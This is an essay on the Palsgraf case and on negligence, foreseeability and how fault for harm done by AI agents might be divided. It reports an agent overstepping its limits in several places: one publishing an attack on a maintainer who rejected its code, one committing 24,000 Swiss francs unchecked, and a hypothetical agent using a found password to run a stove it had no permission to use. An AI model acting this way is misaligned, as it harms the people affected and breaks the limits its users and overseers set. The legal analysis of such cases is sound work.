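# The Palsgraf problem: unforeseeable victims, proximate cause and harm done by AI

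## The 1928 case and its two answers

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, decided in 1928 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, is one of the best-known cases in American law. It concerns negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The judges had to decide whether someone who acts carelessly is liable to a person nobody would have expected the act to hurt. Lawyers now ask the same question about AI systems, whose harmful behaviour may surprise the people who built them.

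The accident happened on Sunday 24 August 1924 at the East New York station in Brooklyn. Helen Palsgraf, a 40-year-old janitor and housekeeper, was waiting on the platform to take her two daughters to Rockaway Beach. A train for another destination stopped and began to pull out, and two men ran for it. The first got on without trouble. The second, who was carrying a parcel, jumped aboard and seemed about to fall, so a guard on the train reached out to help him in while a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. The parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper and held fireworks, dropped onto the rails and exploded. The blast, or perhaps the panicking crowd, knocked over a tall coin-operated scale, which fell on Palsgraf. She suffered bruises and shock. Several days later she developed a stammer, which she still had at the trial.

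Palsgraf sued the railroad as the guards' employer. A Brooklyn jury heard the case over two days in May 1927, and the railroad's lawyers called no witnesses. The trial judge told the jurors that the railroad had no duty to inspect passengers' parcels, and to consider whether the guards had been careless in handling the man boarding the train. The jury awarded Palsgraf $6,000. Little (2007), in *Palsgraf Revisited (Again)*, reads the judge's instruction as an invitation to make the railroad pay Palsgraf for carelessness towards somebody else. That reading is largely fair, although the judge also mentioned the safety of people waiting for other trains.

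The railroad appealed and lost, 3 to 2, in December 1927. Edward Lazansky, the presiding judge, dissented. He accepted the jury's finding that the guards had been careless but thought their carelessness too remote from the injury, because the man who carried explosives into a crowded station had committed a separate act of negligence. The railroad then went to the Court of Appeals, which reversed the decision by 4 votes to 3 on 29 May 1928 and dismissed the claim. Across the three courts, seven of the thirteen judges had ruled for Palsgraf.

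### The five elements

The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove five things in a negligence case. FindLaw's *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Case Summary* explains them using the facts of the accident.

The plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her. The judge decides whether that duty exists. For Palsgraf, the issue was whether the railroad owed her any care in how its guards helped another passenger onto another train. The plaintiff must then show breach, which is conduct that falls short of reasonable care. This is usually for the jury, and the jurors here could find it in the decision to shove a man onto a moving train. She must also show cause in fact, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the breach. The jury normally decides that too. Palsgraf could show it easily, because without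 the push the parcel would not have fallen, and without the explosion the scale would have stayed upright. Proximate cause, the limit on how far liability follows the consequences of a careless act, is harder, and it also usually goes to the jury. Finally, there must be an injury, which Palsgraf's doctors described to the court.

The seven judges of the Court of Appeals split on whether an unforeseeable victim is a problem of duty or of proximate cause. The choice matters because it affects who decides the case. A judge can rule on duty as a matter of law, early in a case, whereas proximate cause may go to the jury whenever the judge thinks the call is not easy, according to Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter for law students. The plaintiff therefore has a better chance of reaching a jury if the problem is one of proximate cause, since a judge who treats it as one of duty can end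 the suit first.

### The majority: a wrong to the plaintiff herself

Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge and later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, wrote the majority opinion in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). He started from the idea that negligence is a relation between people, so careless conduct gives someone a claim only if it was careless towards them. Whether it was depends on the foreseeable risk. In the opinion's best-known line, Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Someone who drives recklessly through a crowded street wrongs the other travellers because anyone paying attention can see the danger to them, but the same driving on a race course would not be wrongful.

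The perceiver in that sentence is a reasonable person in the defendant's position at the time. Lawyers call a harm foreseeable if such a person would have anticipated it. People whom an act foreseeably puts at risk are in the zone of danger. Someone outside it who gets hurt is an unforeseeable plaintiff, and Palsgraf has been the standard example ever since.

Cardozo reasoned that the guards saw an unsteady man with a small parcel, and nothing about the parcel suggested that it could hurt a person standing well away from it. If they wronged anyone, they wronged the parcel's owner, and only in respect of his property, since they were trying to keep the man himself safe. Palsgraf could not sue for that wrong, because a plaintiff sues for "a wrong personal to her". Cardozo added that even if a guard had thrown the parcel down on purpose, he would not have appeared to threaten Palsgraf's safety,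 and an accident could not create more liability than a deliberate act. Without a breach of a duty to Palsgraf there was no tort, or civil wrong, so Cardozo had no reason to ask how far its consequences reached. He therefore did not need to decide causation, the ground on which Lazansky would have decided the case.

To show what the opposite view would imply, Cardozo imagined a guard who stumbles over what looks like a discarded bundle of newspapers, which anyone may kick or tread on. The bundle turns out to be a can of dynamite. Cardozo expected his readers to agree that a passenger injured at the far end of the platform has no claim against the guard. He then replaced the bundle with a valise left by a porter. The guard may now have been careless towards the valise's owner, but the distant passenger was in no more visible danger than before, and Cardozo saw no reason why carelessness towards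 a stranger's luggage should give that passenger a claim. The example is effective against anyone who accepts its first half. A reader who thinks careless people should pay for whatever they cause will answer that the two guards differ, since only the second did anything wrong.

The opinion also makes an exception for forces known to be destructive. A person who launches one may still be liable even if it takes an unexpected path. If the possibility of an accident would be clear to an ordinarily prudent person, the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Cardozo's example was shooting, which is so dangerous to anyone within range that the law demands foresight close to that of an insurer. The guards fell outside the exception only because they did not know, and could not have known, what was wrapped in the newspaper.

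Cardozo accepted that foreseeability may be a question for the jury where different inferences are possible. Here the judges could settle it themselves because everyone conceded that the parcel looked harmless. Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, nonetheless argues that the point of the decision was to transfer power from juries to judges to make one special class of cases more predictable. On that reading, the discussion of relations and wrongs matters less than the practical result that a judge overturned a $6,000 verdict.

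### The dissent: a duty to everyone, and a line drawn somewhere

William Andrews, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority's idea of duty too narrow. He argued that a driver who speeds recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. In his view, everybody owes the world at large a duty to refrain from acts that unreasonably threaten the safety of others. Once someone commits such an act, everyone it in fact injures may complain, including people outside what would generally be thought the danger zone. As Little points out, Andrews did not claim that we owe the whole world a duty in everything we do. The act must first threaten somebody, and whether it does still depends on foreseeability.

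Andrews supported his view by pointing to claims that courts already allowed. Children could recover damages for the negligent killing of their father, and a husband for the loss of his wife's services, though nobody thought the defendant had been careless towards the children or the husband.

A duty that wide needs a limit, and Andrews found it in proximate cause. Every event has endless consequences, he reasoned, and the law declines to trace them beyond a certain point because of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice". He wrote, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule about fires. If a negligent railroad's sparks light a man's haystack, and the haystack sets fire to his house and his neighbour's, the man can recover and the neighbour cannot, although the railroad's carelessness burned both houses just as directly. Andrews accepted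 that one might regret where New York drew the line, and noted that courts in other states had drawn it elsewhere.

In place of a rule Andrews offered "hints". The careless act must at least be something without which the injury would not have happened. Beyond that, a court should consider:

- whether there was a natural and continuous sequence between cause and effect;
- whether the act was a substantial factor in producing the result;
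- whether the connection was direct, without too many intervening causes;
- whether the cause was likely, in the usual judgment of mankind, to produce the result, or prudent foresight could have predicted it;
- how remote the result was in time and space.

Nearly all of these favored Palsgraf. The railroad conceded in its brief that the explosion was the direct cause of her injuries. She was perhaps twenty-five or thirty feet from the explosion, possibly less, and the scale fell at once. Only the scale came between the blast and her injury. Foresight was more difficult, since Andrews accepted that nobody would expect a dropped bundle to hurt a woman standing at that distance. He looked back to the explosion instead and asked what might ordinarily be expected to follow from it. Given an explosion like this one, he wrote, injury in some form to a person on the platform was "most probable".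 He therefore could not say as a matter of law that the push was not the proximate cause, and he would have let the verdict stand.

The dissent depends on that step, which is its weakest part. If the explosion is taken as given, almost any injury nearby is foreseeable, but the guards had no way to foresee the explosion itself. Andrews argued from fairness that a careless person should make good every injury that results, and that the law limits liability only because it has to stop somewhere, not out of sympathy for the wrongdoer.

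### What critics made of the two opinions

Palsgraf's lawyer first challenged the majority's facts. Cardozo had placed the scale "at the other end of the platform, many feet away". The trial record does not support this, and *The New York Times* had reported the distance from the explosion as "more than ten feet". In a motion for reargument, the lawyer suggested that Cardozo had confused Palsgraf's position with that of her daughter Lillian, who had gone to a newsstand at the far end. The New York Court of Appeals refused the motion. In its order, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), the majority replied that even if Palsgraf had stood nearer, she was not so near that a reasonable person would have foreseen injury to her from a falling package "not known to contain explosives".

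On the majority's own premises the reply is a good one. What put Palsgraf outside the danger was the innocent look of the parcel, and thirty feet or ten makes no difference to that. Little defends Cardozo in the same way: the only people visibly at risk were the man himself and anyone close enough for the effort of getting him aboard to touch them. Little goes further and takes the order as proof that Andrews agreed, which is more than it shows, since the three dissenters concurred only in the result. And distance could have mattered if Palsgraf had been standing right beside the guards. They would then have owed her some care, if only against being knocked over, and the court would have faced a question that Cardozo expressly left open, namely whether a defendant who has been careless towards the plaintiff must pay for harm of a kind nobody expected. (Both opinions cite *Re Polemis*, an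 English decision of 1921, on that point.)

William Prosser, the leading American writer on torts of his day, complained in *Palsgraf Revisited* (1953) that both opinions "beg the question shamelessly" by stating propositions as dogma without giving reasons. The complaint is largely fair. Cardozo defined negligence as a relation and then found that Palsgraf was outside it, while Andrews defined it as a wrong to everyone, which already included her. Both offered some further support. Cardozo gave the dynamite example and a history of how negligence grew out of older claims for direct aggression, and Andrews pointed to the claims of bereaved children and husbands, but none of this would persuade a reader who started on the other side.

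Prosser also wondered how the court could ignore that Palsgraf was a passenger, to whom a railroad might owe more care than it owes a stranger. Little answers that Palsgraf's lawyer had not argued the case on that basis, and an appeal court could hardly decide it on a theory that nobody had put to the trial judge.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, makes a more philosophical objection, denying that a plaintiff must have been wronged personally in order to recover. Suppose a builder searches the records with great care and concludes that one woman is the sole owner of the house next door. The builder then carelessly destroys the house, and a second owner appears whom no reasonable search would have found. Ramakrishnan argues that the builder must compensate the second owner too, though she was as unforeseeable as Palsgraf. Cardozo's defenders can reply that the builder did foresee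 her under a general description, as "an owner of that building", but Ramakrishnan finds this strained. The law on shooting is also hard to reconcile with Cardozo's view, because a gunman who aims at one person and kills another, unforeseeably present, is liable for that death. Cardozo noticed such cases and set them aside as a possible survival of older and stricter rules.

These examples count against Cardozo's reasoning more than against the outcome. The builder was careless because he risked destroying someone's house, and that is exactly the harm the hidden owner suffers. The guards were careless because they risked causing a fall or breaking a parcel, but Palsgraf was hurt in a different way. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts in virtually all legal systems, including those of Germany and Italy, reject negligence claims for utterly unforeseeable injuries. Palsgraf would probably have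 lost in most of them, on one ground or another.

### How American courts received the case

Cardozo had tried out his argument before the case reached him. In October 1927, two days after the lawyers argued Palsgraf's case in the lower appeal court, he attended a meeting of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The institute publishes Restatements, which are summaries of American common law that courts may adopt or ignore. The group discussed an invented case much like Palsgraf's. In the minutes, Ramakrishnan finds a sketch of Cardozo's later opinion and the outline of a rival view from Learned Hand, another eminent judge. Hand had always supposed that people are responsible only for those consequences of their acts that they should anticipate. The first Restatement of Torts followed Cardozo.

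The third did not. The institute adopted the relevant part of the Restatement (Third) of Torts in 2010, and its drafters took foreseeability out of duty. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) explains that foreseeability now counts towards breach, so juries normally decide it, while judges may still deny a duty in a whole class of cases for a stated reason of policy. The drafters also dropped the term "proximate cause" and asked instead whether the harm was of the same general type as the harm that made the conduct careless. This is closer to Andrews in one respect, since a risk to anybody is enough to start the inquiry. It would not necessarily have helped Palsgraf, because an explosion is a different type of harm from a fall or a broken parcel. David Owen, a law professor, protested in 2009 that the drafters had discarded the best of both opinions: Cardozo's account of duty,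 and Andrews's insight that juries should weigh many considerations of fairness.

A Restatement does not bind courts, and states have disagreed about the new approach to duty. Arizona and Iowa, for instance, have accepted it, while Delaware and Indiana have rejected it. Wisconsin's courts say they follow Andrews, so a duty to anyone is enough, even if that person is not the plaintiff. Steenson reports that most courts still treat foreseeability as part of duty.

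*The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011), the fullest survey of the state courts, found that a clear majority treated the plaintiff's foreseeability as a question of duty, as Cardozo had. Yet Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had written in 1990 that Cardozo's rule "remains the minority rule", and that most states continued "to muddle along" with Andrews's approach to proximate cause.

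The two statements are twenty-one years apart, and some courts may have changed their approach in between. Mark Geistfeld, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of states "now follow" the case. But Posner and Cardi were probably also counting different things. Posner meant a rule that bars claims by unforeseeable plaintiffs, as opposed to a loose inquiry into how close the act was to the injury. Cardi recorded the element under which courts say they consider the plaintiff's foreseeability, and a court can consider it under duty without treating it as Cardozo did. Cardi found that few courts treated foreseeability as a categorical matter, as Cardozo had, and that most preferred to leave it to the jury even when they called it part of duty. In those states a plaintiff like Palsgraf has to argue that she was foreseeable, as Cardozo required, but a jury often decides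 the question, as Andrews would have allowed in her case.

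## Does unpredictable AI behaviour escape negligence law?

Most American negligence claims depend on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Palsgraf lost because nobody would have expected a dropped parcel to hurt her. A person hurt by an AI system may face a wider version of this problem, because the company that trained and released the system may not have expected it to behave that way towards anyone.

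### The argument for a liability gap

Curtis Karnow doubted in 2016 that ordinary tort law could deal with robots that learn. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) summarises his reasoning. Every doctrine a victim could use, including strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), depends partly on foreseeability. But a learning robot interacts with its surroundings in such complicated ways that neither its actions nor any resulting harm is legally foreseeable.

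Erdélyi and Erdélyi add examples from image recognition. One research team trained a system on ten pictures of wolves, all with snow in the background, and ten of huskies, none with snow. The system learned to identify wolves by the snow, so it labelled a husky in a snowy picture as a wolf. In another experiment, changes too small for people to see made a system identify a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. People do not make mistakes like these, so someone trying to imagine what might go wrong would be unlikely to think of them.

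Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that unpredictable behaviour could leave an injured plaintiff with no one to hold liable. The plaintiff must first show that someone acted carelessly. Releasing a system is careless only if it creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, and if the people who built the system could not predict its behaviour, a reasonable person in their position could not have done so either. Even if she finds a careless act, such as skipping a test, she must still show that it led to her injury, and a system that goes on learning after its sale may have picked up the harmful behaviour from surroundings the developer did not control. She cannot sue the machine, because it is not a legal person. If the argument is right, no human being has legally wronged her, and she bears the loss herself.

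This argument is most persuasive for machines that nobody has much experience with. Huberman's examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and a security robot that knocked down a toddler in a shopping mall, all fairly new in 2020. The argument is less persuasive once people have watched similar systems fail for years. A developer may then know that such systems sometimes cause harm, and roughly what harm, even without being able to predict what one will do on a given night. Similarly, a fire insurer knows that some of the houses it covers will probably burn, but not which ones.

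### How much of an accident must be foreseeable

Courts dealt with freak accidents long before AI. In *Re Polemis*, which both Palsgraf opinions cite, stevedores carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that some damage to the ship was foreseeable but that the spark was not. The Court of Appeal still made the ship's charterers pay for all the damage, because the fire was the direct result of a careless act.

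Huberman doubts that this rule would close the gap, although it looks like the one a victim of AI would want. The plaintiff would still have to show a careless act, and an act is careless only if some damage is foreseeable. The rule also excluded damage from independent causes, and a court might treat what a machine had learned since its release as an independent cause.

In any case, the rule did not last. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship that spilled the oil, furnace oil caught fire on the water and damaged a wharf in Sydney. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. But some of it had congealed on the wharf's slipways, and under *Polemis* that minor damage was enough to make the defendant liable for the fire as well. The Privy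 Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, thought this unjust. It held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", a point Cardozo had left open in *Palsgraf*.

After that, much depended on how courts defined a kind of harm. On a November evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lighted paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle went exploring there. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, its paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed them, because burns were a foreseeable result of a boy playing with a paraffin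 lamp. Lord Reid wrote that a "known source of danger" had caused the accident, and that the unforeseeable way in which it did so was no defence. Lord Jenkins thought it absurd that a boy could recover damages if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not if it exploded in his face.

The best-known American example is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi decided in 1949. A young man was cleaning his employer's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of one of the machines, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside. The machine exploded and killed the young man. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, his family won at trial. The employer appealed and lost, because an explosion should be expected when gasoline is used near a flame, however the fire reaches the gasoline.

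Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, applies the case directly, arguing that developers know AI models behave erratically, so erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk. The particular form it takes should therefore matter no more than the rat did in that case.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, reaches a similar conclusion by sorting the ways in which AI can do harm. If a system malfunctions, the damage is usually what one would expect from the malfunction. If a person misuses it, existing law can deal with that person. The difficult cases are alignment failures, in which a system pursues a different goal from the one people gave it. Nobody can easily foresee a specific alignment failure, but experts constantly warn that such failures will happen. Lior therefore wants courts to define the harm broadly. She argues that AI companies know about the problem and sell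 their systems anyway, and that under a narrow definition they would cite the difficulty of foreseeing specific failures to avoid liability altogether. Her argument about what companies know is the stronger one, because the need to deter them may be a reason to change the law but is not evidence of what a developer could have foreseen.

Some commentators have also suggested treating a learning system's behaviour as a superseding cause, a later event so unexpected that it frees the original wrongdoer, here the developer, from liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, predicts that this defence will usually fail. It discusses *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a New York case in which a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a man into a vat of boiling liquid. The man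 sued the contractor for not securing the site. The court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable, because the contractor did not have to anticipate exactly how it would happen. According to the note, courts once asked whether the risk of the particular injury would by itself have made the defendant's conduct careless. Most now ask whether the injury was among all the risks that together made the conduct careless, which is much easier to show.

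### A stove at night

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, controls the kitchen appliances in a home. One evening its owner asks it to have breakfast ready early. At two in the morning it turns on the stove, the kitchen catches fire, and the fire burns a guest asleep in the next room. The guest sues the developer.

The developer's lawyers will describe the harm as narrowly as they can. They will say that the agent misread a calendar entry, issued this sequence of commands to these appliances, and so lit a burner that had a towel lying on it. Nobody could have foreseen that, and on this description the guest loses. But almost every other plaintiff, including the boy in Edinburgh, would also lose on this approach, with or without AI, because any accident becomes unforeseeable when described in enough detail.

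The guest's lawyer will say that an agent with control of a stove started a fire while nobody was awake to stop it. A reasonable developer would have foreseen that, because stoves cause fires and agents make mistakes. The misread calendar is then comparable to the rat. This description also points to what the developer should have done, such as making the agent ask before it turns on anything hot, or having the burner shut itself off after a few minutes.

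The lawyer could go further and say only that an agent acted wrongly. Any developer can foresee that, so the guest would win on this point. But so would everyone else, including someone whose agent ordered the wrong groceries or insulted an employer.

No rule specifies which description a court should use. Lior notes that the Restatement (Third) of Torts leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. A jury would probably choose something like the middle description, because most people would explain the accident that way. That is a guess, though, and the developer's lawyers would ask the judge to end the case before a jury heard it.

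Cardozo's opinion also suggests asking whether a model is more like the harmless-looking parcel or a gunshot, his example of a force known to be destructive. A developer can hardly compare its model to the parcel, because it made the model and knows that such systems misbehave. The developer is more like the man who brought the fireworks, if it resembles anyone at the station. The owner of the household agent, who bought a product that was supposed to be safe, is much more like the guards.

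A model is also not much like a gunshot, because most of what it does harms nobody and the harm it can do depends on what people have connected it to. For example, a model that suggests recipes is unlikely to start a kitchen fire unless it also controls the stove. The comparison with a destructive force therefore fits best where the model controls something that was already dangerous.

### Whether foreseeability still limits anything

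Nine months after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal decided a similar case the other way. The factory in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) used baths of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius, with loose asbestos cement covers. Somebody knocked a cover into a bath. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come in with a message for the foreman. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years. Only experiments after the accident showed that great heat made the covers give off water, which turned to steam and threw out the liquid.

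Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*, arguing that burns from a splash were foreseeable and that the eruption was only a larger splash. The judges disagreed and treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. Huberman compares the two cases and finds both approaches arguably plausible. The outcomes followed from how each court described the risk, which was burns in *Hughes* and burns from splashing in *Doughty*. Huberman asks which approach courts should take to AI, and whether releasing a machine that can develop new behaviour might be careless in itself.

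*Doughty* also contains the best argument against defining AI harm very broadly. The trial judge had ruled for Doughty because everybody knew that some substances explode in great heat, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution to keep them out of the bath. Lior's reasoning is close to this, with "AI systems sometimes misbehave" in place of "some substances explode". Lord Justice Diplock answered that the factory would then use its furnace at its own risk, however carefully it checked what went in. That would be strict liability, and negligence law gave the plaintiff no right to it. Huberman makes the same connection, describing strict liability as what remains when a court defines the risk so generally that the activity itself becomes the wrong.

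Lior's view survives this objection, but only in a narrower form. Foreseeability of a general kind of harm may be enough for proximate cause, and the plaintiff still has to prove breach. In both *Hughes* and *United Novelty* the defendant had done something plainly careless before anything strange happened. Many American courts test for carelessness with a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. Conduct is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

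B < P × L

Suppose that each year one agent in 100,000 starts a fire at night, and the average loss is $1 million. The expected loss is then $10 per home. A developer is careless if it leaves out a safeguard costing $2 per home, but not if the safeguard costs $50, at least when fires are the only danger it would prevent. The calculation is impossible if the harm is described as "an agent acting wrongly", because that covers both a house fire and a ruined meal, and nobody can put a single probability or loss on the two together. A plaintiff who describes the harm so broadly gets past proximate cause but then has to describe it more specifically to prove breach.

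Foreseeability also changes as people learn. The factory escaped liability because of what the trade knew at the time, and a second factory that ignored the experiments could not have used the same defence. Suppose the household agent had no permission to use the stove but found the password in an email and used the stove anyway. If nobody had ever known an agent to do this, the developer's position would resemble the factory's. It would stop resembling the factory's once reports of similar behaviour had circulated among developers.

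### Which victims were foreseeable

A plaintiff who shows that her kind of injury was foreseeable has not necessarily shown that she was a foreseeable victim. In *The Wagon Mound*, the Privy Council quoted an English judge, Alfred Denning, who had listed separate things a defendant may need to foresee, citing *Palsgraf* for the person injured and other cases for intervening causes.

*Doughty* shows how the two questions affect each other. Diplock pointed out that a splash could burn people only within about a foot of the bath, while an eruption could burn people over a wide area. Describing the foreseeable harm as a "splash" or an "eruption" therefore also set the zone of danger. Likewise, if the foreseeable harm from the stove is a fire in a home at night, the people at risk are those in the building, clearly including the sleeping guest, and perhaps those next door. It is much more doubtful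 that they include a cyclist hit by a fire engine three streets away, and a court that follows Cardozo could reject the cyclist's claim without denying that the fire was foreseeable.

The broadest description of the harm, "an agent acting wrongly", sets no such boundary. Under that description, everyone an agent might affect is in danger, so the developer owes something like Andrews's duty to the world at large. Many states would reject that account of duty. In states that have adopted the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff has less to prove on this point.

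An AI agent that works online can harm people far away, but its victims may still come from an identifiable group. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an operator left a coding agent free to find bugs in other people's software, propose fixes and write a blog. The maintainer of one project rejected the agent's contribution and reported that it then wrote and published an attack on him. Perhaps nobody could have named him in advance, but he belonged to a small, definite group of people whose projects the agent was likely to approach, and who were most likely to be harmed if it behaved badly.

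### Dividing fault between developer and user

Yao agrees with Lior that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class and that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between the people involved. Both the developer of the household agent and its owner could have foreseen that an agent might act wrongly, so foreseeability alone gives a court no reason to blame one more than the other. A California law of 2025, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading simply that the system acted autonomously. Yao observes that this law does not settle how they should share responsibility either.

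Yao proposes that courts examine the log of what the user asked and what the agent did. A court would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had taken a high-risk step without confirmation. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported on a man who had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, since he chose the goal and the agent chose the means. The developer or whoever deployed the agent may therefore be liable for letting it make large financial commitments unchecked, although a user who had knowingly given it unlimited authority to pay would share the blame. The result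 would be similar in the stove case if the log showed that the agent lit the burner to make breakfast.

How much this matters to the victim depends on the state. In states where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, the injured guest can collect everything from the developer, which must then pursue the owner for a share. Lior recommends this rule when several parties control an agent, so under her approach the guest does not have to wait for the defendants to settle their shares. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the guest needs the division that Yao wants.

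The two scholars disagree more sharply about an agent that abandons its task. Yao likens it to an employee on a "frolic", an old legal term for going off on one's own business instead of the employer's. An employer is not liable for a frolic, so the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Lior denies that an AI agent can go on a frolic, because it exists only to carry out the tasks people give it, and she would hold whoever had most control over it responsible. Yao's solution oddly places the least predictable behaviour outside negligence altogether. This is close to what Karnow feared, except that the victim is compensated. The solution also relies on logs that the developer or deployer usually controls, so Yao would let courts count missing or selective records against the company that should have kept them.

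## Proposals to change the rule for AI

A person hurt by an AI agent has a fair chance of winning a negligence case if the court describes the foreseeable harm broadly, but no rule requires the court to do so. Several legal scholars want the result to depend less on that choice. Cecil Abungu would change how judges decide whether a duty of care exists. Ketan Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but extend it. David Vladeck and Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for some harm without proof that they were careless.

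### A duty to anyone an agent injures

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, attributes the unpredictability of AI agents to "abstraction choices", or decisions about what a design will leave out, whereas many scholars treat it as a fixed property of the technology. The engineer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning specifies what earns a reward and leaves the agent to find out how to get it. Developers could use models that are easier to follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer opaque ones because these perform better. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they chose.

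The developer's choice is limited, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees. Often the only real alternative is not to release the agent. Releasing it is still a choice, and that is enough for Abungu's argument, which offers a reason to relax the test out of fairness. The argument does not show that the developer could have foreseen any particular injury.

The proposal covers suits against developers for personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. When deciding whether the developer owed a duty, the judge would treat any personal injury to any plaintiff as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent, the three sources of harm that Lior distinguishes. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause. For these developers, the rule comes close to Andrews's duty to the world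 at large, because a judge could no longer end the case on the ground that the victim was outside the zone of danger.

The effect of a change would depend on the state. Abungu describes three tests for duty and imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies.

Oregon courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. The patient's family would already get past that stage, so Abungu's proposal would change nothing there.

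Courts in Iowa and Nebraska follow the Restatement (Third) and presume a duty of care, but a judge may set it aside for a strong policy reason. An AI developer might argue that AI is so valuable to health care that the law should not burden it with open-ended obligations. Abungu thinks this argument could conceivably succeed now, and proposes limiting such exceptions to extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security.

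New York's courts examine the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. The developer would argue that the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable company could have anticipated. A judge who agreed could end the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the agent had malfunctioned, been misaligned or been misused, and whether somebody suffered a personal injury as a result. Kentucky's courts abandoned a similarly detailed test in 2013. Abungu reports that they did so mainly because judges had been ending too many cases early in the defendant's favour.

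In the hospital example, the patient is an obvious victim of a scheduling mistake. If the agent's error instead sent an ambulance racing to another hospital and it hit a pedestrian, in New York she would have to persuade a judge that the developer should have had people like her in mind. Under Abungu's rule she would not have to.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who write on tort law, object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries demands too much of people and produces no extra care, since nobody can take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count towards breach and proximate cause, that compensating victims matters too, and that the rule might encourage developers to choose more transparent designs. The point about design is the strongest, because if a more transparent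 design would have prevented an injury, the developer could have guarded against it without knowing what form it would take. Esper and Keating are right about injuries that no amount of care would have prevented, but in those cases the plaintiff should lose on breach anyway.

A more serious worry is that plaintiffs would still lose over foreseeability, only at a later stage. By Abungu's own account, a plaintiff can still lose on proximate cause if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. The hospital agent's developer could therefore make the same arguments to the jury that it would have made to the judge. A judge can also decide proximate cause without the jury when the answer seems clear. Abungu holds that the problem lies "at the gate, not beyond it", because juries give both sides a fair chance, but bases this on the rules juries are supposed to apply,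 not on how often plaintiffs win. The change would still help victims, since a plaintiff with a jury trial ahead can usually negotiate a better settlement. Palsgraf would have kept her $6,000 under such a rule, unless the judges had ruled against her on proximate cause, as Lazansky wanted.

### Extending negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main form of liability for companies that build general-purpose models, because it covers more cases than product liability does. Product liability, the law on defective goods, applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed. Negligence also covers a company that lets thieves steal a dangerous model or loses control of one it was using internally. But Ramakrishnan finds two gaps in negligence.

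The duty of care seldom extends to purely financial or emotional harm. Cardozo helped to set that limit too, in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), when he refused to let a lender recover for negligence from accountants whose careless audit had misled it. For the same reason, a customer defrauded by a carelessly tested AI sales agent has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving out share tips. The trader owes nothing to a listener who loses money, and present doctrine gives courts no basis for treating the developer differently.

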